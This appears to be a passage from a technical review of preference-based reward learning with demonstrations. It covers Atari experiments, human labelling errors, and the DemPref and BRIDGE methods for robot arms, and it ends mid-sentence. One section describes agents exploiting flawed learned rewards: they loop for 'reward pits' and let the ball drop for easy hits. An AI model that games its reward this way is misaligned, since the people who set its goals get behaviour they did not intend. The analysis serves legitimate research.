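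Rare rewards are still a problem in current research. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) treats them as a separate, harder test, because real robot recordings often mark only whether each attempt succeeded or failed, which gives no basis for comparing short clips. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley-Terry model with a separate probability for ties, so a tie no longer has to count as half a vote for each side. This describes annotators' answers more accurately, but it would not solve the problem in Montezuma's Revenge, because a model can predict every tie correctly without learning what earns points.

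### What automatic labels add

Automatic labels are never ties, because they always favour the demonstration. Suppose the first 500 comparisons in a game are all ties. The lowest possible loss on these alone is 0.693, which a flat reward achieves. Adding 1,000 automatic labels cuts the share of ties to a third and the lowest possible loss to 0.23. A flat reward would still have a loss of 0.693, so the model now has to learn some difference between the expert's play and the agent's to reduce its loss.

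Automatic labels should help most where ties are common and the expert is much better than the agent. They did raise scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. In most other games they made no significant difference, and in Breakout they lowered the score.

The effect was largest in Private Eye, where adding ordinary labels to demonstrations made the agent do much worse than imitating the expert alone. Pure imitation is unusually hard to beat in this game. Hester and colleagues' imitation agent averaged 43,048, or 59% of the expert's score, compared with 8% in Hero, 6% in Q\*bert and 2% in Montezuma's Revenge. Even training on the real score did no better than imitation in Private Eye.

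Ibarz and colleagues do not explain why ordinary labels did so much harm. The system rescales the reward model's output to the same standard deviation in every game, which may have contributed. If most labels are ties, the output is nearly flat, and rescaling makes its small random variations as large as the meaningful rewards in other games. Training on them would gradually lead the agent away from the expert's route. Automatic labels give the model a real difference to learn, and with them the agent scored 52,000, more than Hester and colleagues' agent, which learned from the real score.

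None of the expert's demonstrations in Breakout show the best strategy, tunnelling, in which the player breaks through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears many bricks without any risk of a miss. Scores depend heavily on whether the agent discovers tunnelling, but the automatic labels train the reward model to prefer screens from mediocre play. Hester and colleagues' agent used the same recordings with the real score and reached 308, nearly four times the expert's best game. Poor demonstrations therefore do not prevent good play if the reward is accurate enough.

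### Strong and weak demonstrators

The expert scored lower than the no-demonstration baseline in Pong, Breakout and Enduro, and demonstrations brought no significant gain in any of them. A large gain therefore seems to require a demonstrator who is better than the agent.

However, a weak demonstrator does not always do harm. The agent won at Pong by 19 points with or without recordings of an expert who usually lost. The same recordings may have done some harm when Hester and colleagues used them with the real score, since their agent won by 11 points with them and 17 without. Demonstrations lowered the Enduro score in both studies. Ibarz and colleagues blame the expert's relatively poor driving, and Enduro is the only game where every agent they trained beat the expert.

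A strong demonstrator is not enough either. In BeamRider, the expert scored four times as much as the agent that learned from the recordings, and the recordings did not help with the real score either. An agent that only imitated the expert scored 366 points, about 2% of the expert's average. Hester and colleagues found that in most games, imitation could not reproduce all of the expert's actions even on the recordings. They suggest that people may use information that the agent's input leaves out. The A3C agent scored 10,000 points in BeamRider from labels alone, so better play was possible, but the Q-learning agent could not learn it from this expert.

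Seaquest is the clearest case of good demonstrations going to waste. The player commands a submarine with a limited supply of air and has to surface regularly. Normally, a player who never surfaces soon loses the last submarine and can earn no more points. But the system hides the end of each game from the agent, so after a small penalty the agent simply carries on in a new game. Surfacing also takes time that the agent could spend shooting. If a trip to the surface costs as much as five missed targets and the penalty is worth only three, staying down until the air runs out is the better choice. (These numbers are invented, but Ibarz and colleagues describe this trade-off.)

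Comparisons also make it hard to learn how much surfacing is worth. Bringing a full load of divers to the surface earns far more than shooting an enemy, but a label shows only which clip is better, not by how much. The agents never learned to surface in any set-up, with or without demonstrations. The expert surfaces often in the recordings, so imitation encouraged surfacing while the learned reward discouraged it, which may be why demonstrations seemed to do slight harm.

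Hester and colleagues' agent reached 12,362 on Seaquest using the same recordings and the game's real score. This suggests that neither the expert's skill nor the recordings caused the poor result here. Demonstrations can save labels only if the agent could have learned the task from those labels, and under the rules of this experiment it could not learn to play Seaquest well from them.

### Fading out the imitation

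If the expert's level holds the agent back in Enduro, the agent should improve once it no longer has to imitate the expert. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by gradually phasing out the margin loss, the part of training that favours the expert's actions. Scores rose in Enduro but dropped in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

The drop shows that demonstrations do more than give the agent a good start. By the time the loss had faded, the agent had seen more of the game than it would have found alone, and the annotator had labelled clips of that play. If the agent had only needed help reaching those parts of the game for the first time, the learned reward should have been enough to guide it from then on.

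One likely reason it could not is the distance between rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 300 steps away, or 20 seconds of play, counts for only 5% of its full value. Even a perfect reward model therefore gives an agent little guidance in the middle of a long stretch without points, while the expert's recorded actions guide it at every step. The learned reward was also far from perfect in these games, where agents with frozen reward models went badly wrong. The agent may also have forgotten what it had learned only from the demonstrations, a risk Brown and colleagues mention for systems that later train on comparisons.

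No single plan for the margin loss therefore suits all nine games. An agent should imitate the expert only until it outperforms them. In a task without a score, a person would have to judge when that has happened, for instance by comparing recent clips of the agent with clips from the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues used the same fixed loss for every game in their main experiments, so the harm they measured in Enduro is partly a result of this choice and not an unavoidable effect of demonstrations.

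### Complements and substitutes

Ibarz and colleagues found that the four games that gain most from demonstrations, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert, also gain from further labels once demonstrations are available. Demonstrations make additional labels more valuable in these games, so it makes less sense to describe their benefit as a label saving, which suggests that demonstrations reduce the need for labels.

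Comparing the effect of extra labels with and without demonstrations distinguishes the two cases. In Q\*bert, doubling the labels to the full schedule lowered the baseline's score, but more labels improved the agent with demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, extra labels raised the score only with demonstrations.

This is because a label's usefulness depends on the clips it compares. In a hypothetical game with ten rooms, 100 labels might be enough to learn what matters in each room. If the agent never leaves the first room, the next thousand labels add almost nothing to what its reward model has learned. If demonstrations take the agent through all ten rooms, it can make use of 1,000 labels. The demonstrations therefore make 900 more labels useful, without replacing any.

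Labels also add to what the agent gains from demonstrations, because labels from the later rooms improve the reward there. The agent needs that better reward to do more than copy the expert imperfectly. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hester and colleagues' agent earned 576 points from imitation alone, while the 2018 study's agent earned 3,000 with demonstrations and the full label schedule. *SENIOR* (2025) also links exploration and labels, but without an expert. It combines a method for selecting comparisons with exploration guided by preferences.

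BeamRider shows a weaker version of this pattern. Without demonstrations, the agent scored highest with a small number of labels and did worse with more. With demonstrations, extra labels improved its score, but even with the full label schedule it scored barely higher than the baseline did with 3,400 labels.

In Enduro, by contrast, additional labels improved the baseline but did not help the agent with demonstrations. Demonstrations and labels each make the other less useful here, but demonstrations are a poor substitute because labels alone lead to better driving. In Pong, a small number of synthetic labels is enough to master the game, which leaves little for demonstrations or further labels to improve.

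In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, labels become useful only once the agent has demonstrations, so it makes sense to collect more labels at that point, at least until the score stops rising. Using fewer labels makes sense if the agent could already learn the task from labels alone and only needs to reach the same level sooner. Q\*bert is the only one of the nine games where both apply. With demonstrations, the agent beat the baseline using a sixth of the labels, and it did much better still with the full label schedule.

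## Do the savings hold when people do the labelling?

People labelled clips in only one of the 2018 conditions, where the agent always had demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues ran it with 6,800 human labels and with 3,400, but they never trained an agent on human labels alone. Their claim about human time therefore assumes that the synthetic oracle's labels can stand in for a person's and that a person gives 750 labels an hour. If human labels are less useful than synthetic ones, agents need more of them with or without demonstrations. The percentage saved changes only if that increase is proportionally larger or smaller with demonstrations than without, and nobody can tell which without runs on human labels alone.

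The labels for those runs would have cost less than $600 at the US minimum wage. One full-schedule run without demonstrations in each of the nine games would have needed 61,200 labels, or 82 hours of labelling at the assumed speed. Single runs are noisy, but the full-schedule human runs with demonstrations were also single runs.

### The human runs

The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Like the contractors in the 2017 study, they were told to judge only what they could see in the clips. The agents trained on their labels had no automatic labels, so the fair comparison is with agents that had demonstrations and ordinary synthetic labels.

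Human labels led to better results than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, probably because the annotators rewarded helpful behaviour that earns no points directly. Human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and similar results in the other five games. In Pong, a few synthetic labels were enough, but the agent trained on human labels still improved significantly with more of them.

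Ibarz and colleagues also checked how closely the learned rewards followed the game's score. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions within a clip, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, though, it followed the score about as well as a model trained on synthetic labels. Hero was similar. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the model trained on human labels did not match the score, so the problem in those games began with the learned reward rather than the agent's attempts to maximise it.

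Some of the gap may come from how often new labels arrived. The contractors labelled about every six hours and the oracle after every iteration, so an agent with human labels had twelve times as long to exploit a fault in its reward model before new labels could correct it. Ibarz and colleagues do not report testing the oracle with the same delay. They discuss two other causes, labelling mistakes and a difference between what annotators reward and what the game rewards.

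### Mistakes

The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. The reward model allows for one answer in ten being random. Half of those would be right by chance, so this covers an error rate of only 5%, the bottom of the range.

To measure the effect of mistakes alone, Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to synthetic labels at several rates. They used the full schedule and demonstrations but no automatic labels, as in the human runs. Error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

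They do not explain why this game is so sensitive, but the likely reason is that points are scarce. If one clip in a hundred contains a point, only about 10 of 500 pairs have a clear winner. Annotators who wrongly pick a winner in 5% of the ties then create about 25 false preferences, more than twice the number of real ones. If a fifth of clips contain points, 160 pairs have a clear winner and the same error rate creates only 17 false preferences. False preferences favour either clip at random, so they would cancel out in a large dataset, but a network trained on a few thousand labels can easily memorise some of them.

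Random mistakes can therefore explain part of the failure in Montezuma's Revenge, but not the results in Breakout or Pong, where the same error rates did little harm.

### Rewarding what looks like progress

In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent learned to let the ball drop sometimes because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive as a result. Deaths don't lower the game's score, and an agent has to risk many of them to learn the route. If an attempt to reach a key succeeds once in 20 tries, not trying is better whenever the penalty for dying is more than a nineteenth of the key's reward.

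The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Christiano and colleagues published the guide they gave their contractors in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues say their own annotators had the same instruction to judge only visible outcomes. In the guide's list for Breakout, hitting the ball comes before breaking blocks. The guide also calls any clip that shows the agent dying "definitely bad". But for Pong, it says the ball should go past the opponent, so the annotators' preference for hits in that game did not come from the guide.

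Later work confirms that instructions affect labels, though not always for the better. In a human study in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained one group to judge clips by how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible decisions. Rewards learned from this group's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from a control group's labels. Another group learned to judge clips by the total reward within them, which is what the Bradley-Terry formula in the Atari system assumes, and its labels gave comparatively poor results. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes how an annotator's choice between a risky step and a safe one can also depend on how capable they think the agent is. Two careful people could therefore disagree about a jump in Montezuma's Revenge without either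 making a mistake.

Human labels backfired in games that are hard to explore, where one might expect them to be most useful. When the oracle would have rated two clips equal, the contractors preferred the one in which the agent was heading somewhere promising. Their labels produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, pointless behaviour.

Such a trap can arise, for example, if annotators prefer clips in which the character walks towards a ladder, and the reward model learns to give each such walk a reward of 1. The agent can collect this reward every ten steps by walking towards the ladder, going back and repeating. With the system's discount of 0.99 per step, the loop is worth about 10. A key that gives a reward of 10 but lies 100 steps away is worth only about 3.7, so the agent keeps repeating the loop instead of going to the key.

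The agent would gain nothing from the loop if walking back lost as much reward as walking forward gained. But an annotator who sees isolated 1.7-second clips can't balance the rewards, or even notice that the agent has made the same walk fifty times. The reward model can't detect the repetition either, because its input covers only the last four observations. Labelling throughout training protected agents from the loopholes of frozen reward models, but it helps less here. New labels correct a reward model when it departs from the annotator's judgement, but the annotator may go on preferring the clips that keep the agent in the loop.

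Demonstrations avoid this problem because the expert plays the whole game. The recording shows a continuous route past the ladder to the key and beyond, and the margin loss favours the expert's next action at every point along it. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations guide exploration consistently where human reward shaping does not. Their runs with human labellers limit this conclusion, because all of those agents had demonstrations and the one in Montezuma's Revenge still did badly. Its reward discouraged it from following the expert's route.

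### What newer studies find about human labels

Most research on learning from comparisons still uses scripted labels, and human labels often disagree with the true reward far more than the Atari contractors' did. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a typical disagreement rate of about 25% between human labellers, although that figure comes from work on language models. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the true reward in two datasets of a simulated hand turning a pen. It found that 60% of the labels in one and 55% in the other contradicted the true reward, and it describes this as noise. But random labels would contradict it only half the time, so at least in the first dataset people were probably judging by some other standard.

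People sometimes judge clips by a better standard than a scripted teacher does. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), annotators comparing clips of a simulated robot in a maze considered which way it was heading, which the scripted teacher did not. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most of its five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy, but it gives no count of these cases. The interface also showed each clip's true reward to help with doubtful pairs, so the volunteers' labels were not purely human judgements.

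The number of labelling errors is a poor predictor of how much harm they do. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared simulated annotators whose mistakes depend on what the clips show with simulated annotators who err at random. Mistakes between physically similar clips were often fairly harmless, since such clips tend to deserve similar rewards. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly similar ones, and the agent still learned, but it failed completely when the same share of errors was random.

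Other patterns of error were worse than random errors, especially mistakes on pairs that were both similar and close in predicted reward. With 10% of labels wrong, the simulated patterns were harder to learn from than random errors in 83% of cases on three walking and running tasks. Li and colleagues used an algorithm designed to filter out random errors, which may exaggerate the difference, and they leave studies with real people to future work. Even so, the result makes the Atari noise test less reassuring, because the error rates of 5% to 10% that did little damage there were for random errors, and a tired contractor's errors would not be random.

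Reward learning also becomes harder when several people supply the labels. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from 10 to 100 people while keeping the total number of labels constant. A strong model that assumes everyone has the same preferences did markedly worse as the group grew. Flipping a further 10% of its labels lowered its score from 77 to about 70. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also attributes its difficulties with crowdsourced labels to conflicting preferences among annotators. Christiano and colleagues had already suspected that their agents were held back by inconsistency between contractors and by having too many labels from a few parts of the game.

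Some evidence is more favourable to human labels. *Uni-RLHF* found that crowdsourced labels were competitive with synthetic ones in most of its environments. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the methods tested did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. Scripted labels are therefore not always better than human ones, and a method's results with one kind may not carry over to the other.

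Unlike the oracle, people skip some comparisons, which adds to the labelling time. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that people struggle to choose between similar clips, and tests methods with simulated annotators set to skip rates of 50% and 70%. These rates are assumptions. At 4.8 seconds per comparison, collecting 6,800 usable labels would take 9 hours if annotators answered every question, 18 if they skipped half and 30 if they skipped 70%. The 84 minutes of recordings for Q\*bert would equal 15% of the labelling time with no skipping, 8% at the 50% skip rate and 5% at the 70% rate.

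Demonstrations could also change how many pairs people skip. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) note in *DAPPER* that clips from a single policy tend to look alike because each update changes the policy only slightly. They get clearer comparisons by pairing clips from separately trained policies. Demonstrations should make early comparisons easier, but might make later ones harder if every clip shows the agent following the same expert.

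### Too high or too low?

The closest substitute for the missing control is the 2017 study, in which agents learned from human labels without demonstrations. Human labels there often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones, so each was worth roughly 0.6 of a synthetic label. Take a game where the agent needs 6,800 synthetic labels without demonstrations and 3,400 with them. The saving with human labels then depends on whether the handicap is the same in both conditions:

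| Worth of a human label without demonstrations | Worth of a human label with demonstrations | Human labels needed without demonstrations | Human labels needed with demonstrations | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 11,333 | 5,667 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 11,333 | 3,400 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6,800 | 5,667 | 17% |

If the handicap is equal, the percentage of labels saved stays the same, but the hours saved increase because recording the demonstrations takes no longer. With recordings as long as Q\*bert's, the net saving would rise from 35% to 41%.

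Q\*bert looks more like the second row. The 2017 agent, which had no demonstrations, did well on synthetic labels but never got past the first level on human ones. The 2018 agent learned from demonstrations too, and did about as well with either kind of label. Short clips of Q\*bert can be confusing to label, and demonstrations may have made up for that. This is weak evidence, because the two studies used different learning algorithms and each human result is a single run.

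A robotics experiment gives the idea some support. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the scripted labels for a task in which a simulated arm presses a button. A standard method failed completely. Filtering out suspicious labels raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. But Huang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with clean labels, so the experiment does not show that a demonstration is worth more when labels are bad. They also used no human labels.

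The synthetic result could exaggerate the benefit of demonstrations in Hero and Private Eye. Human annotators can reward progress between scoring events, as they did for the 2017 agent in Enduro, so an agent without demonstrations may learn more from their labels than from the oracle's. The reward pits suggest that annotators would have had less success in a game with many rooms, but only runs with human labels and no demonstrations could settle the question.

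In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with demonstrations scored 3,000 points with error-free synthetic labels but did clearly worse with human labels, so the synthetic result overstates its performance. In Q\*bert, the synthetic figures probably understate the labelling hours that demonstrations save.

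## How many comparisons does one demonstration replace?

Robotics researchers have studied how many labels a demonstration can replace more directly than the Atari experiments do, because someone teaching a robot arm can usually give only a few demonstrations and answer a few dozen comparison questions. The clearest measurements come from the DemPref method, where one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons in three simulated tasks. A newer method, BRIDGE, has a mathematical bound on how much demonstrations help. Both results rely on assumptions that make the learning problem much smaller than an Atari game.

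### A demonstration as a first guess

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref. The method assumes that somebody has already listed the features of behaviour that matter. In one task, a simulated Fetch robot arm has to reach a goal, and there are three features: the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from a box that is in the way. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features,

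$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi),$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature values and $w$ the list of weights. Learning what the person wants from the arm therefore means learning three numbers.

DemPref keeps a belief about the weights, which gives a probability to every possible $w$. At first, all weights are equally likely. The demonstrations $\xi^D$ then turn this into a more informative starting belief, or prior:

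$$b_0(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{\xi^D} w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D)\Big).$$

Weights under which the demonstrations earn a high reward become more likely. The number $\beta$ expresses how far the system trusts the demonstrator. After that, each answer $q$ to a question $Q$ updates the belief by Bayes' rule,

$$b_{i+1}(w) \propto P(q \mid Q, w)\, b_i(w),$$

where $P(q \mid Q, w)$ comes from the same Bradley-Terry formula as in the Atari system.

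Suppose there are only two candidates for $w$, equally likely at first, and a demonstration earns 50 points more under the first than under the second. With $\beta$ = 0.02, the odds in favour of the first become $e^{0.02 \times 50}$, or 2.7 to 1, so its probability rises from 50% to 73%. The person then gives an answer that has a probability of 73% under the first candidate and 27% under the second. This multiplies the odds by 2.7 again and raises the first candidate's probability to 88%. In this example, one demonstration changes the odds by the same factor as one answer.

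With $\beta$ = 0.2, the same demonstration would have moved the odds to about 22,000 to 1. The number of comparisons a demonstration replaces therefore depends partly on $\beta$, which the researchers choose. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues extended DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, which uses 0.02 in most simulations and 0.2 in one where the demonstrations are free of human error.

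The formula for the prior also simplifies the model behind it. In that model, the probability of a demonstration depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of all the other trajectories the person could have shown. The formula leaves out this comparison, so a demonstration can count as evidence for some weights merely because every trajectory scores well under them.

DemPref chooses its questions as well. The original version used a rule called volume removal, which prefers questions whose answers the system cannot predict. Bıyık and colleagues showed that this rule has an absurd consequence: a question with two identical options counts as one of the best possible, since nobody can predict the answer. They replaced the rule with expected information gain,

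$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big].$$

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain given the person's weights. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half of the plausible weights clearly favour one trajectory and half clearly favour the other, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero, so the gain is 1 bit. Such questions are also easy to answer.

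### Why demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues showed that demonstrations are at least as informative before such questions as after them, and this theorem has a short proof. Here $I(w; X)$ is the information that $X$ gives about $w$, and $D$ is the set of demonstrations.

1. If the demonstrations come first, the system chooses its questions in the light of them and receives answers $A$. The total information is $I(w; D) + I(w; A \mid D)$, where the second term is what the answers add once the demonstrations are known.
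2. If the questions come first, the system chooses them without the demonstrations and receives different answers, $A'$. The total information in a set of observations does not depend on the order in which one adds it up, so this total can be written as $I(w; D) + I(w; A' \mid D)$. This step assumes that the person would give the same demonstrations either way.
3. Both totals contain $I(w; D)$, so only the second terms can differ. The system chose the questions behind $A$ to make that term as large as possible, and it could have chosen the questions behind $A'$. The first total is therefore at least as large as the second.

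For example, a person may want the arm to move fast or slowly, and high or low, with all four combinations equally likely. A demonstration would reveal the preferred speed but not the preferred height. One question would settle the speed and another the height. Before the demonstration, either question would provide 1 bit of information, so the system may well ask about speed. The demonstration then adds nothing, and the total is 1 bit. If the demonstration comes first, the speed question would add nothing, so the system asks about height, and the total is 2 bits.

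The third step always holds for a single question. For a series, it also requires the system to plan all its questions together optimally, which is computationally intractable in general. DemPref picks each question for its own expected gain, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut has no general guarantee. A series chosen one question at a time after the demonstrations could, in principle, be worse than one chosen before them.

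In simulations, whether the demonstration came before or after the questions mattered much less than having one at all. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people in each of four tasks, with 15 questions and one demonstration, which was the best trajectory in a large precomputed set. Learning was consistently a little better when the demonstration came first. Without a demonstration, the results were significantly worse, especially after only a few questions. The researchers used only one demonstration because the two orders gave almost the same result with more. The theorem is a reason to record demonstrations at the start, but adding one later makes the results only slightly worse.

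### When to stop asking

Each answer usually leaves less to learn, so at some point another question is no longer worth the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost $c(Q)$ and choose the question with the highest value of

$$I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q).$$

The system stops asking questions when even the best one has a negative value, meaning that the information expected from it is less than the penalty for asking it. If the penalty is 0.1 bit per question, for instance, the system stops once every question is expected to provide less than 0.1 bit.

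The proof that this is the right moment to stop relies on answers overlapping. On average, the system learns no more from a question asked later than from the same question asked now, because earlier answers may already have provided some of the same information. If the best question now has a value of −0.02, five questions can be worth at most −0.1 in total, so asking more cannot help.

However, this argument assumes the questions are fixed in advance, whereas DemPref uses each answer to choose the next one. An answer that is worth little in itself may lead DemPref to a very informative follow-up, so the rule could stop too early.

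The rule also needs each question's cost in bits, so somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, which the simulations did not settle. In the main test, questions whose two options differed mostly in one feature had a lower cost because they should be easier to interpret. The researchers tuned the general level of the cost on 100 simulated people and tested the rule on 100 others. In all four tasks, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. A test with the same cost for every question gave similar results.

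### The measured exchange rate

To measure what a demonstration is worth, Palan and colleagues simulated a person with known reward weights and had DemPref learn those weights with zero, one or three demonstrations. Besides the Fetch task, they used Driver, in which a car must drive safely along a highway, and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must touch down on a landing pad. A planning program produced the demonstrations by searching for trajectories with a high reward under the true weights. They measured success by the average cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guesses. They ran each condition eight times.

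The table shows how many comparisons the system needed to reach the similarity that it reached with one demonstration and 10 comparisons.

| Task | Comparisons with one demonstration | Comparisons without demonstrations | Comparisons replaced | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

These numbers are approximate. Each run had 25 comparisons in the experiment as described, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or from extrapolation. The numbers also describe a single point on each learning curve, and the exchange rate between demonstrations and comparisons could differ after 5 comparisons or after 50. The system chose its questions by volume removal in all these runs, so the simulated person answered some poor ones. Better questions would make each comparison more informative,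 and a demonstration might then replace fewer of them.

Further demonstrations helped much less than the first. Three demonstrations clearly beat one in Lunar Lander. In Driver, the extra two helped only during the first 10 comparisons. In Fetch, three demonstrations did worse than one, although still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are much harder to produce for Fetch's robot arm than for the other two tasks.

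Extra demonstrations can do harm because the formula for the prior treats them as independent evidence and multiplies their effects. If a flawed demonstration favours the wrong weights by 2 to 1, three with the same flaw favour them by 8 to 1. If each later answer favours the right weights by 2.7 to 1, as in the earlier example, one answer outweighs one flawed demonstration, but it takes three answers to outweigh all three. Extra demonstrations help if their errors differ and cancel out, but not if the person, or the planning program, makes the same mistake each time.

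A demonstration can also remain useful after it has shaped the prior. In a variant that Palan and colleagues call iterated correction, the person ranks two new trajectories together with the demonstration, and the winner takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This guarantees that every question contains at least one sensible option. The researchers generated 100 demonstrations and tested the variant with the best and the worst of them:

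| Task | Quality of the demonstration | Questions with iterated correction | Questions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Worst of 100 | 10 | Far more than 25 |
| Driver | Best of 100 | 10 | About 20 |
| Lunar Lander | Worst of 100 | 10 | About 20 |
| Lunar Lander | Best of 100 | 10 | About 15 |

The variant helped more when the demonstration was poor, presumably because the system could easily find something better to replace it with. Part of the gain may come from each answer containing more information. A ranking of three trajectories has six possible outcomes, so it can convey up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two, but it also takes the person longer.

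### Fifteen people and a robot arm

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a physical Fetch arm. Six had some experience of robotics, and none had used the system before. The arm had to get as close as possible to a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant trained it with inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations given by steering the arm from a keyboard, and with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation and showed the participant three of that policy's attempts on the real arm, with the objects in new positions.

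Participants judged the arm trained with DemPref better at the task and said they would prefer to use DemPref in future (p = 0.02 for both). The arm trained on demonstrations alone often did not try to reach the goal. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the test layouts the block was closer to the arm than during training.

However, the participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many of them struggled with the keyboard controls and DemPref required only one demonstration instead of five. Several complained about the wait, because the system took about 45 seconds to generate each of the 15 questions, which adds up to 11 minutes of the roughly half-hour training. One participant found it hard to tell what the questions were about. With only 15 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in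 ease of use.

In a later study by Bıyık and colleagues, participants rated questions chosen for information gain as easier than those chosen by volume removal. The study found this with 15 people in two simulated tasks and with 12 people using the physical arm. Participants in the original study had answered volume-removal questions, so its null result may not apply to the improved system, which uses information gain. The later study did not compare the improved system with training from demonstrations alone.

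Neither study shows how many comparisons a human demonstration replaces, because no group trained the arm with comparisons alone. The first study's design does allow an estimate for demonstrations after the first, based on simulation. The researchers chose five demonstrations for one system and one demonstration plus 15 comparisons for the other because a simulated agent learned about equally well from both. The four extra demonstrations therefore replaced about 15 comparisons, or fewer than four each, well below the 10 that the first demonstration replaced in the simulated Fetch task.

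The waiting time also affects how much a demonstration saves. When a comparison takes 45 seconds to generate, the wait alone is more than nine times as long as an Atari label takes. Replacing 10 such comparisons would save seven and a half minutes of waiting, which is probably enough time to steer the arm to its goal at least once. If the system generated comparisons instantly, the same demonstration would save much less time.

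### Searching only near the expert

DemPref uses demonstrations to narrow down the reward. BRIDGE, which Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, uses them to narrow down the policies that the agent may try. It works in three steps:

1. From $n$ demonstrations, the system learns a policy by behavioural cloning and estimates how the environment responds to each action.
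2. It draws a boundary around the cloned policy and discards every policy outside. The boundary should be wide enough to include the expert's policy with high probability.
3. In each round, it picks the two remaining policies whose comparison would reduce its uncertainty most. It runs both, asks which trajectory is better and updates its estimate of the reward. It then discards policies that can no longer be the best.

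The boundary is a limit on the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the trajectories of two policies differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each policy always takes the same action in a given state, the squared distance is the probability that an episode reaches a state where the two policies would act differently. For example, if two policies disagree only in a corner of a maze that they reach in 9% of episodes, the squared distance is 0.09 and the distance is 0.3.

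Macuglia and colleagues prove that the expert's policy lies within the boundary with probability $1-\delta$ if its radius is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left[a + b\left(1 + \sqrt{L\Big(1 + \frac{2a}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big)}\right)\right].$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability of any state and action that the expert ever visits at a given step. The term $a$ covers errors in the cloned policy, and $b$ covers errors in the estimate of the environment. Both grow with the number of states and actions. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ matters most. With 100 times as many demonstrations, the radius becomes roughly 10 times smaller.

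The formula shows how fast the radius shrinks as demonstrations are added, but the radius it gives is too large to be practical. The small gridworld in the paper's experiments has 16 squares, five actions and episodes of 10 steps. With 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the formula gives a radius of at least 34 for it. No two policies are more than 1 apart, so a radius that large excludes none of them. Getting the radius below 1 would take well over a million demonstrations. BRIDGE does discard policies in the experiments, so it must use a much smaller radius there than the proof requires.

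### The regret bound, term by term

The main theorem concerns regret. In each round, the agent runs two policies, and its regret for that round is the amount by which their average score falls short of the best policy's score. Over $T$ rounds, with one comparison in each, the total regret is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\ln\Big(1 + \frac{T}{n}\Big)} + \frac{\sqrt T}{\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

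The first term is the regret from learning the reward from comparisons. The factor $\sqrt T$ means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls. Earlier theory for learning from comparisons alone has the same factor. The demonstrations enter through the logarithm. All the policies inside a small boundary behave alike, so running the wrong one cannot add much regret.

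The second term arises because the system doesn't know exactly how the environment works. It also shrinks with more demonstrations, but it grows if the expert rarely visits some states. When $\gamma$ is small, it takes many demonstrations to cover those states often enough.

The bound hides constants and logarithmic factors. If they are all set to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.01, the terms for 200 comparisons are as follows:

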